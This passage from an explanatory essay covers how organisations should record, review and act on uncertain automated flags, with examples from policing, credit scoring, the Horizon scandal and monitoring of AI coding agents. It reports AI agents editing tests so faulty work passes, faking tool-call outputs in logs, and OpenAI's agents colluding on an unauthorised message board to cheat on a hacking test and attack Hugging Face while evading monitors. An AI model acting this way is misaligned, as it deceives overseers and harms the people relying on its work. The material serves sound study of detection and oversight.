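Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely on a facial-recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before holding a line-up. The city also agreed to audit the cases since 2017 in which it had used the technology to obtain a warrant. A Maryland law that took effect in October 2024 bars police from treating a match as the sole basis for probable cause and requires prosecutors to tell defendants when facial recognition was used.

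A ban on relying "solely" on a match is weaker than it sounds, because the detectives in the Williams case could have argued that they complied, since they also had a line-up. Detroit's condition on holding the line-up is better because it addresses where the second piece of evidence comes from.

### Circular corroboration

The line-up mostly repeated the match it seemed to confirm. The software had searched a huge collection for a face like the one in the video. The contractor, who knew the thief only from that video, then looked for the same resemblance among six photographs. An innocent man whom the software picked because he looked like the thief was likely to stand out among the six.

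Circular corroboration happens when a second system or person repeats the first flag and someone counts the repetition as independent support. The second source depends on the first one's output, which is a different problem from the errors detectors can share because they read the same transcript. The software company might share its flag on the invoice agent with a partner, which adds the agent to a list of suspicious software. Another of the company's tools then checks that list and raises its own alert. An investigator now finds a flag, a partner's listing and a second alert, all based on one score of 8.

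If the partner lists every agent the company flags, the listing adds no information, and the probability for an average flag stays at 8.3%. An investigator who gave the listing the monitor's likelihood ratio of 45 would calculate 80%, and giving the second alert the same ratio would raise that to 99.5%.

Human reviewers can produce a milder version of this problem. A reviewer who reads the title "Agent tampered with invoice test" and then skims the transcript might agree with 95% of real flags and 80% of false ones. Agreement from this reviewer would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, raising the probability that the flag is real from 8.3% to 9.7%. The file would still show that a person confirmed the flag. Automation bias makes such reviews more likely.

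A review can still be useful when the reviewer has already seen the flag, provided the reviewer could have reached a different conclusion if the flag had been wrong. The three people who cancelled the Kenwood alert had seen it, but they could recognise a bag of crisps, which the software couldn't. A reviewer of the invoice session who checks the test file's history also adds evidence.

### When a score becomes a decision

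A common legal question is whether the organisation that produced a score or the one that acted on it made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells it to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the decisions.

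Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating the probability that a person will meet payment commitments can itself be such a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with that person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when this probability was low.

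The Court was worried that no one would explain the score if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked. The same problem arises when one company sells a misuse detector and another uses it to close customers' accounts.

The judgment doesn't forbid such scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions, subject to safeguards, when a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. The judgment also doesn't cover every flag, since a flag on a session in which an agent edits a test may involve no personal data and have no serious effect on anyone. It is harder to say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. A firm that closes nearly every flagged account almost certainly does so, even if an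 employee clicks the button to close it, while a firm whose reviewers reject eleven flags in twelve has a good argument that it does not.

### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts have had a rule that made computer output hard to question. From 1984, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Lawyers found this burdensome, and Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. Courts then went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

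The Post Office was by then installing Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often treated it as theft or false accounting by the subpostmaster, the person who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters in cases that involved Horizon data. In theory, subpostmasters could rebut the presumption that the computer was working properly with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that would have shown one.

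Some of the prosecuted subpostmasters had signed accounts that matched Horizon's figures because they couldn't otherwise open for business the next day. Some pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft. The signed accounts and guilty pleas then looked like support for Horizon's figures, though the subpostmasters had signed and pleaded only because of those figures.

In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, finding that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about the software's problems. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

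The presumption still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether and how to change it. Restoring the 1984 rule would be difficult, because nearly all evidence now passes through a computer and few prosecutors could prove that every phone and camera was working. The ministry therefore asked which kinds of computer evidence a new rule should cover, and suggested treating routine material, such as breathalyser readings, differently.

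The presumption that the company's monitor was working correctly would establish only that it gave the invoice session 8 out of 10, though a careless lawyer might claim more. Even when the monitor works perfectly, it produces eleven false flags for every real one, so a court could accept that it had worked and still know almost nothing about whether the agent had cheated. A reform aimed only at malfunctions would not fix this problem. The defendant would also need the detector's false alarm rate, which someone would need to have measured.

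## What the record of a flag should contain

Nobody can properly check a flag months later unless someone saved the details when the detector raised it. Suppose the software company's whole record of the invoice session reads "Agent tampered with tests. Severity high." The first sentence could be the monitor's output or a reviewer's finding. "High" could describe the score, the chance of tampering or the harm. The record also doesn't identify the session, so a reader can't find out which meaning was intended.

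### A record that someone else can check

The person who later reads the flag might be a reviewer that afternoon, an engineer wondering in August why the agent lost its access, or a lawyer for an overcharged customer. Here is the same flag, rewritten to answer the questions they would ask.

| Question | Field | Entry for the invoice session |
|---|---|---|
| What does the log show? | Observation | After a test failed, the agent changed the expected total from 19.99 to 20.00 (session 48213, messages 31–34, transcript and file history linked) |
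| What might that mean? | Inference | The agent may have changed the test to hide a fault in the function |
| What raised the flag? | Detector and version | Test-tampering monitor, prompt version 12, with the model's name and release date |
| How strong was the signal? | Score and threshold | 8 out of 10, flags above 7 |
| How likely is tampering? | Probability and assumed base rate | About 1 in 17, if 0.2% of sessions involve tampering |
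| How good is that estimate? | Analytic confidence | Moderate: 20 of 340 similar flags were real (95% interval 4% to 9%) |
| How bad would it be? | Severity | If real, customers pay the wrong amount until someone repairs the function |
| What else could explain it? | Innocent explanations still open | The old total was wrong, or someone asked for the change |
| Where has nobody looked? | Not examined | The issue tracker, messages outside the session, the function's results on other invoices |
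| Has a person checked? | Review status | Unreviewed, 3 June, 10:14 |
| Has anything changed since? | Corrections and recipients | No corrections. Alert sent to the two people listed |

People who disagree about the agent's motive can still accept the observation, because it contains no verdict, and the message numbers let them check it in a minute. Requiring message numbers also makes the detector more accurate, according to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to building scanners (detectors that search logs). Language-model scanners sometimes report content that clearly isn't in the transcript, and making them cite the relevant passage reduces such claims.

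The version matters because different models can reach different verdicts from the same instructions. Mohl and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identical prompts for finding flaws in tests of AI agents. In one conversation from a test that simulates a shop's customer service, a customer mentioned an order's tracking number. GPT-5.4 treated this as a leaked answer and gave the most severe grade, 3, while Sonnet and the human grader gave 0. A record that named only "the leak scanner" would omit the model, which is the most likely cause of the mistake.

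Without the threshold, a count of flags is hard to interpret. On 298 transcripts that Mohl and colleagues used for development, the GPT-5.4 leak scanner raised 35 flags with a threshold of grade 2 and 92 with a threshold of grade 1. Recording the base rate also helps, because anyone can then recalculate a flag's probability if the estimate changes. If the company later learns that 2% of sessions involve tampering, the invoice session's probability rises from 6% to about 39%.

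A reviewer can use the fields on innocent explanations and unexamined evidence together to decide what to do next. These fields can also expose a detector's blind spots. Mohl and colleagues found that scanners reported missing software as a fault in one test, although the test's designers had left it out on purpose. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had a similar problem when it used language models to look for cheating in its own tests. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the models wrongly flagged legitimate solutions much less often once they could read the intended solutions.

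### From unreviewed to a finding

A flag starts as unreviewed and becomes confirmed, refuted or unresolved after a person examines the evidence. "Unresolved" means the reviewer looked and couldn't tell, so it shouldn't be used for alerts that nobody opened. A system that offers only "open" and "closed" mixes unresolved flags and unopened alerts with false alarms. Agreement from a second detector belongs in its own field, because letting a program set the status to "confirmed" would turn a flag into a finding without human review.

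The status can change more than once, and each change should add a line instead of replacing the last one:

| Time | Status | Reviewer and reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June, 10:14 | Unreviewed | None. The monitor scored the session 8 |
| 3 June, 15:40 | Unresolved | Reviewer A read the transcript and file history, which don't show where 19.99 came from |
| 5 June, 09:20 | Refuted | Reviewer B found a request from 28 May to correct the expected total, and calculated 20.00 by hand |

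If Reviewer B had calculated 19.99 and found no such request, the status would have become "confirmed". That would establish that the agent changed a correct test so that faulty work passed. Whether it meant to deceive anyone would still need a separate entry. The refutation likewise applies only to the inference. The agent did change the test, so that observation stays in the record.

The correction then has to reach the people who saw the original alert, so the record must list them, including anyone the system forwarded it to. The correction should arrive through the same channel as the alert, because someone who got a text message may never open the dashboard. It should also start with the changed status, so that nobody overlooks it as the principal of Kenwood High School did.

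Some recipients will have acted on the flag before the correction. If a manager suspended the agent on 3 June, the system should ask that manager to confirm they have read the correction and to reconsider the suspension. If a partner firm put the agent on a list of suspicious software, it needs to remove the entry and tell everyone who relied on it. The company should also correct any published total that counted the session as tampering. The alert should display the words "Unreviewed at 10:14 on 3 June" and a link to the current record, so that any screenshot of it includes both.

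### Stated limits in the Hugging Face investigation

A much larger case shows how investigators can describe the limits of what they know. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examines the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and used an unauthorised message board to cheat together.

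The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July 2026, dates that OpenAI chose, though nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. Wijk and colleagues list what they left out, such as earlier message boards that agents had used in training and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. They also disclose that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. In the web version, the publication date, the dates covered and a note on these redactions appear above the first paragraph.

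They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and roughly 1,300 transcripts. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It found the action for 93 messages and, for each of six more, the agent they believed had written it. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone doesn't quite support that, since the 95% interval for 99 out of 100 starts at about 94.5%. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

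A record's observation field describes the log, which may not match what happened. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the known fakes were small, obvious experiments, but there may have been better-hidden ones. If the agent could have altered the log, the record should include that fact.

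To read the transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. In each search for a type of behaviour, the model picked out relevant passages, explained them, gave them a category, rated their importance from 1 to 5 and justified the rating. Wijk and colleagues report several kinds of error by these AI readers:

- One left out a large amount of data when it made a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time.
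- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- The search for faked tool calls missed those by the agent that had started the message board.
- The readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an attacker described a malicious code change as a network diagnostic, the AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the attackers. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. These admissions are more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because readers learn from them which conclusions to doubt. An anecdote about an agent's motives warrants more caution than the number of messages on the board.

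Stating a limit also led to better evidence. After their second visit to OpenAI, the investigators had about 285 transcripts and warned in their draft that these contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI estimated the share at roughly 30% and invited them back to study a much larger set. They discovered the faked tool calls only after that invitation. They also corrected a smaller mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, but it was an agent's name.

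Even in this careful report, one number is easy to quote without its context. The opening summary states that 700 agents took part in the attack. An appendix explains that the figure came from a search by GPT-5.6 Sol and includes agents that did preparatory work, such as looking online for exposed passwords and keys.

### Checking the detector behind the record

The probability in a flag's record is only as reliable as the tests of the detector. Dubois and colleagues recommend having people label a sample of the detector's results and comparing their labels with its output. The sample should include both flagged and unflagged cases. Ideally, the labellers don't know the detector's output or what result the researchers expect. One careful person may be enough to decide whether a command failed, but a judgement call such as whether a response is harmful needs several people.

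Their example shows why the record should include the version of the instructions as well as the model. They built a scanner to detect when a model refused a cybersecurity task. A search for words such as "sorry" missed refusals phrased differently, so they switched to a language model with four categories. It chose the right category for 99% of 400 samples. While reviewing the results, they noticed that some models gave up and claimed the task was impossible, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this.

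The 99% therefore applies to the old definition. They then compared the new version with the same validation set. Those samples had prompted the change, so the comparison may make the new version look better than it is. Mohl and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing their scanners before testing them on new transcripts. The share of real violations that the GPT-5.4 scanners caught ranged from 25% for unclear answer formats to 93% for guessable questions. A company should record the error rates for the behaviour flagged, not an average across everything the detector looks for.

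Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 confirmed violations are needed to estimate the share caught to within 8.5 percentage points, if the true share is 85%. When one transcript in ten contains a violation, people must read about 1,000 to find that many. Mohl's team reviewed extra flagged transcripts to save time but still fell short of 100 for every type of flaw. At the software company's base rate of 0.2%, people would have to read about 50,000 randomly chosen sessions.

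Reviewing extra flags also requires a correction. Suppose the company reviews 200 of a day's 2,176 flagged sessions and 200 of the 97,824 unflagged ones. Each flagged session in the sample represents about 11 others like it, and each unflagged one about 489. If reviewers find 17 real cases among the flags and one among the unflagged sessions, the estimated miss rate is

$$\frac{1 \times 489}{17 \times 10.9 + 1 \times 489} \approx 73\%$$

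The true rate is 10%. About 96% of such samples would contain no missed case at all, and would give an estimate of zero.

A broad first search makes the estimated miss rate steadier. Dubois and colleagues suggest such a search for rare behaviour, and CAISI started with deliberately "overzealous" reviewers that flagged, for example, every internet search. The company could begin with the 5,000 sessions in which an agent edited a test file. Of those, 2,824 are unflagged, and they contain all 20 missed cases. Each session in a sample of 200 unflagged sessions would represent about 14, so finding one missed case would give an estimated miss rate of 7%, and finding two would give 13%.

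CAISI also advises keeping the human labels for later checks. Dubois and colleagues recommend validating the whole scanner again when a vendor replaces the model, and reusing the labels would save work then. The company would still need some new labels, because the old ones won't cover new kinds of behaviour.

This guidance is sensible but rests on limited evidence. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of it comes from informal experiments and anecdotes, and CAISI lists the reliability of transcript review among the problems that need more work. The sources also share authors, so their agreement is only partly independent. A CAISI researcher who worked on the cheating investigation co-wrote the scanner guide, as did two others who worked with Mohl.

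### Keeping records short enough to use

The objection that people stop reading caveats applies to these fields if they hold sentences like "This alert may be inaccurate", which would be equally correct on every alert and give the reviewer nothing to do. A caveat like "The transcript doesn't show whether anyone asked for the change" is specific to the session and gives the reviewer something to check. The company could keep warnings that apply to every flag on a single page about the monitor, and use the alert for what is specific to the case.

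The team running the flagging system could test whether a caveat works by leaving it off a random half of similar alerts. If the caveat is meant to make reviewers check the issue tracker, and they check it equally often without the caveat, it isn't helping them. It may still belong in the full record, because an engineer or lawyer with one disputed case will read more closely than a reviewer with a long queue.

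The other objection is cost. If someone spent two minutes writing up each of the day's 2,176 flags, the work would take about 73 hours. But software can fill in most of the fields:

| Who fills it in | Fields |
|---|---|
| The monitoring system | Link to the evidence, detector and version, score, threshold, time, recipients |
| A table that the company updates | Probability, base rate, number of past reviews, usual severity, sources the monitor can't read |
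| A language model, as a draft | Observation, inference, possible innocent explanations |
| A person | Finding and reasons, innocent explanations ruled out, any change to the usual severity or confidence |

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that already records much of this. Three models each return a category of cheating, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. A separate mark shows whether the cheating directly led to a successful solution. CAISI's reported results count only detections with an average confidence of at least 5. That average is a score, not a probability, so it belongs in the score field.

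The company pays for human work only on the flags that people review. If writing down the reasons adds a minute to each of 200 daily reviews, it adds a little over three hours of work a day. Storage is a bigger concern, since transcripts are long and may contain customers' data. A company that deletes transcripts after a month should at least keep the cited messages for any flag that led to action or is still in dispute, or the link in the record will no longer work.

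Most fields can stay behind a link, but every copy of the flag should include four things: the logged action, how likely the suspected behaviour is, the review status with its date, and a link to the current record. They fit in a ticket title: "Unreviewed, 3 June: agent changed expected invoice total after test failed. About 1 in 17 such flags is real." The system should generate this line from the record so that nobody has to remember to include the uncertainty.

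A monthly total needs a different line, because it has no single status. Instead of "65,280 tampering incidents in June", the chart could read "65,280 flags in June. Reviewers checked 600 at random and confirmed 50." A director could work out from this that roughly one flag in twelve was real.

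## Choosing when to alert and how to act before the facts are known

When a flagged session has an 8.3% chance of tampering, the software company also needs to weigh how disruptive each response would be. Opening the session takes a reviewer a few minutes, while suspending the agent stops work for everyone who uses it. An 8.3% chance can therefore be high enough to justify a review but far too low to justify a suspension.

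### The cost-based threshold

Suppose the company is considering an action on a case that is real with probability $p$. Acting on a harmless case has a cost, $C_{\text{false}}$, which covers the wasted time and any damage the action does. Failing to act on a real case also has a cost, $C_{\text{miss}}$, which is the harm the action would have prevented, minus the cost of acting. Acting has the lower expected cost when

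$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}} \quad\text{so}\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a needless review counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed case as a loss of 500, review is worthwhile when the probability of a real case is above 1/501, or 0.2%. If wrongly suspending an agent counts as a loss of 200, suspension requires a probability above 200/700, or about 29%. At the flag's probability of 8.3%, the expected loss is about 41 from leaving the case alone, less than 1 from a needless review, and 183 from a wrongful suspension. The flag therefore justifies a review but not a suspension.

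Other responses have thresholds of their own. The costs in this table are invented, and a missed case costs 500 throughout.

| Response | Cost if the session was harmless | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Review the session | 1 | 0.2% |
| Hold the code change until someone has reviewed it | 10 | 2% |
| Suspend the agent | 200 | 29% |
| Close the user's account | 5,000 | 91% |

The company can hold the invoice change immediately, even though flags that score below 10 have only a 6% chance of being real. If the reviewer then finds that nobody asked for the new total and the function still rounds wrongly, the probability that the flag is real rises to about 90%. That is high enough to suspend the agent, but not quite high enough to close the user's account.

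$C_{\text{miss}}$ covers only the harm that the action would prevent. Holding a change prevents nothing if customers are already using the faulty function. If reviewers recognise only half of the real cases they read, a review prevents about half as much harm, so its threshold doubles to 0.4%.

The more severe the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to justify acting. In an earlier example, there was a 0.6% chance that an agent had deleted customer records, which would take 1,000 hours to repair. A pause is worthwhile if it would prevent that loss and a needless pause would waste less than about six hours of work.

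The formula compares an action only with doing nothing. A session that scores 10 has a 38% chance of being a real case, which exceeds the 29% needed for suspension. But a quick review, followed by suspension only if the case is real, would lead to much smaller losses than suspending every such agent. Suspension should come before review only if serious harm could occur before the reviewer finishes.

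### Working with too few reviewers

At a threshold of 0.2%, all 2,176 of the day's alerts are worth reviewing. If the company can review only 200, choosing them at random would find about 17 real cases. Reviewing the 160 sessions that scored 10, plus 40 of the others, would find about 62.

The next alert in the queue would still have a 6% chance of being real. Reviewing it would prevent about 30 units of expected harm at a cost of 1, so the company has a good reason to hire more reviewers. Until it does, reviewing one alert means leaving another unread.

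Cases that differ in severity should be ranked by expected harm, not by probability alone. A 6% chance of a fault that would cost 5,000 has an expected harm of 300, while a 38% chance of one that would cost 100 has an expected harm of 38. The company can apply the same idea before any flag is raised. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring agents according to the risk of their work, so an agent that checks loan applications would get more attention than one that summarises meetings.

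A second detector can shorten the queue. If it confirms 90% of the real flags and 10% of the false ones, 362 alerts remain, of which 45% are real. Reviewing 200 of those would find about 90 real cases, but the second detector would have discarded 18 other real cases.

A second review by a person is most useful when it could change the decision. If one reading leaves a session at 25%, just below the threshold for suspension, another hour of checking may be worthwhile, whereas it would probably change nothing for a session at 1%. Hu's *Safety-Flag* results support sending doubtful verdicts to people, but those people would never see the errors a detector makes confidently.

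Weak alerts with a common cause can go to one reviewer as a batch. For example, a change in tax rates might lead agents to edit expected totals in 300 sessions. The reviewer could confirm the new rates once, then check a random sample of sessions. Even if 30 sampled sessions were all harmless, almost 10% of the batch could still be real problems, so the reviewer also needs to verify that the new rates explain each edit. A simple program could do this.

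Some reviews should go to sessions that no detector flagged, because the company can't otherwise learn what its monitor misses. If 20 of the 200 daily reviews went to a random sample of these sessions, reviewers would miss about one real case a day among the weaker alerts they no longer read. Over 250 working days, they would read 5,000 unflagged sessions and expect to find about one case of tampering. Finding none would rule out, with 95% confidence, that the monitor misses more than roughly 25% of cases. If the monitor began missing half of all cases, the year's sample would probably contain about five.

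### Keeping the false alarm rate under a bound

An organisation may want a guarantee about false alarms before it switches a monitor on. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple way to get one. As a language model produces its output, a second model repeatedly estimates the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate drops below a cut-off, $\lambda$. A higher cut-off catches more unsafe outputs but causes more false alarms.

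To set the cut-off, the developer collects $n$ harmless cases from the setting where the monitor will run, and counts how many of them, $k$, each possible cut-off would flag. The method chooses the highest cut-off for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. If the next harmless case comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all $n+1$ by their lowest safety estimate. The chance that it is among the $k+1$ lowest is therefore $(k+1)/(n+1)$. With 999 harmless sessions and a limit of 2%, the company could accept a cut-off that flags up to 19 of them.

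This guarantee holds on average across all the samples the company might have drawn, so an unlucky sample could still produce a rate above 2%. A stricter version limits the chance of that. If the company wanted 95% confidence that its own cut-off met the limit, an exact calculation would allow only 12 flags among the 999 sessions, but this stricter cut-off would catch fewer real cases.

Both versions count an alarm at any point in a sequence, which keeps a low error rate on single actions from becoming a high one over a whole session.

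In the experiments, both versions kept false alarms within their limits, but how much the monitors caught depended on the model they used. A detector trained for one set of harmful outputs caught nearly all of them. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, the general-purpose detector Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% at every false-alarm limit tested.

Precision depends on the hit rate and the base rate as well as the false alarm rate, so a bound on the false alarm rate doesn't guarantee a given precision. If better agents brought the company's base rate down from 0.2% to 0.02%, precision would drop from 8.3% to 0.9% even if the false alarm rate stayed within its bound. The company would still receive about 2,000 false alarms a day, but only 18 correct flags.

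The guarantee also fails if the work changes, just as the false alarm rates of Karne's monitors rose on a new set of prompts. The company would need to repeat the calibration when it changes its agents or gives them new tasks.

Schirmer and colleagues' method can instead bound the miss rate, using labelled real cases. With 52 real cases, the number Anthropic had for its classifier, the developer would need a cut-off that missed at most four to keep the miss rate under 10%. In their maths experiment, keeping the miss rate low led to many false alarms. One cut-off usually can't meet tight limits on both errors, so the developer still has to decide which error matters more.

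### How developers sort their own alerts

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence in ChatGPT. Classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and other tools flag an account or conversation. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context and dismiss it, act on a policy violation or send it for further review. A limited number of cases suggest serious real-world harm, and the company investigates these in more depth and assesses their risk against structured criteria. It notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

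The account doesn't report how many cases enter each stage or how often the detectors are wrong. For the last stage, Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, gives a usual figure of 15 to 30 police referrals a year.

OpenAI reports suspected child sexual exploitation far more often. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because possessing an abuse image is itself a crime and software can match a known image almost exactly, whereas violent text often leaves it unclear whether anyone plans to act.

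Anthropic has published more figures, including a 0.4% false alarm rate and a 17% miss rate for Claude Code's two-stage classifier. The pipeline that monitors its internal coding agents produces about thirty summaries a week. That is a manageable number, but it doesn't show how many real cases the earlier layers discarded. Layers also save computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computation for its misuse classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the first check flagged.

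*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's comment for the think tank cep, describes a failure of such monitoring. According to his account of a talk by OpenAI staff, the monitoring system didn't reveal that the agents were sharing exploits on a message board. Staff found the board about two months later, while investigating an outage caused by unusually heavy traffic. In some of their reasoning, the agents had acknowledged that their actions were illegitimate, but nobody had spotted this among millions of records.

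Küsters concludes that nobody has solved the base-rate problem for live alerts based on models' reasoning. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a million harmless records would produce 10,000 false alerts. Staged review reduces that burden, but only if the early stages keep the real cases. Another remedy, suggested by the outage, is to combine transcripts with a different kind of evidence, such as network traffic.

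### Tumbler Ridge and the decision not to call the police

Setting the alert threshold too high can have worse consequences than a long queue. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then a teaching assistant and five students at the local school. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI had identified and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, and had considered telling the police but decided not to.

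She had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's summary of The Wall Street Journal's reporting. OpenAI's threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company concluded the account didn't meet it. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI was cautious because of users' privacy and the distress an unannounced police visit can cause.

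The detector had worked and reviewers had found a violation of the rules, so the dispute is about what OpenAI did next. It used a low threshold for a ban and a higher one for a referral, as the cost-based rule suggests. But a ban does little to prevent offline violence, and in this case it didn't keep the user off ChatGPT. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, disclosed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the attacker had used a second account, which the company discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

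In the letter, dated 26 February, O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat. She said that under the new criteria the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems. OpenAI's April statement still uses the phrase "imminent and credible", so the change is in how much evidence the company needs before it applies those words.

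Lowering a threshold will leave some older cases between the old level and the new one. Canada's AI minister said OpenAI would re-examine cases it had already flagged, but a company spokesperson didn't specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. British Columbia and the local school board sued in a California court on 21 September 2026, the 38th case over the shooting in that court (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI's reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders refused. They also claim that one phone call could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). In November, after Mother Jones published further details of the chats,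 the departing attorney general urged the incoming government to continue the case (CityNews, 2026, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’*).

One argument for a lower threshold is that the possible harm is so large. If a missed attack is thousands of times worse than a needless referral, a probability far below 1% can justify a referral. A second argument is that the police have information the company lacks. The Independent reports that the attacker had a history of mental health contacts with police. Diario Las Américas' *Lo dicho a la inteligencia artificial puede llegar a la policía*, an opinion piece against mandatory reporting, adds that officers had once removed guns from her home and later returned them to their legal owner. A referral would have combined what OpenAI knew with what the police knew.

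The same article questions whether a call would have prevented the attack, since the police had never held the main weapon used at the school or the shotgun used at the home. It also notes that a teenager writing a violent scene may type the same sentences as a person planning an attack. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* quotes experts who worry that detectors may flag members of minority groups more often, and that people who fear being reported may stop using chatbots to talk about their mental health. Therapists can have a duty to warn potential victims, but they have training in judging threats and answer to a licensing body.

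The harm referrals cause depends heavily on what they involve, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one in 10,000 people flagged for violent talk will go on to kill, and that a referral prevents one in five of these attacks. It would take 50,000 referrals to prevent one attack. If each led to an unannounced visit by armed officers, the visits would frighten many innocent people and might cause deaths themselves. If officers first checked firearms records and earlier reports, most cases could end there, though the police would still have received thousands of private conversations.

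The fact that the attack happened doesn't prove it was probable in June 2025. OpenAI has said it would now refer the account, which is evidence that the old threshold was too high, but the company made that judgement knowing the outcome. A better test would be to give experts a mix of old cases, including this one, without telling them what happened next.

Canadian proposals differ on who should set the threshold. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called for a federal law to set it for every AI company. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues for disclosure instead. Geist's later submission to the government, *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026), proposes requiring companies to publish their safety and escalation policies. To assess whether the threshold was sensible, outsiders would also need the number of referrals and the share that police judged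 to be serious.

Canada's Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and would create crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. The bill was still a proposal in October 2026, when the government tabled Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which explains how the bill might affect rights such as free expression and protection from unreasonable searches.

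### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for people who act on uncertain output and for reporting harm before its cause is certain. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on that output), and override the output or stop the system.

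Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented it. Article 14 has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

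Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. A flag alone doesn't trigger this duty, because some harm must have occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. It can file an incomplete report while the cause is still uncertain, as long as a complete one follows.

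These duties are not yet in force for most systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, its reporting duty will in practice start on the same dates.

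The software company's monitor probably falls outside both articles as long as it only checks agents' code. That could change if managers used its flags to judge employees, because the Act's high-risk uses include monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour.

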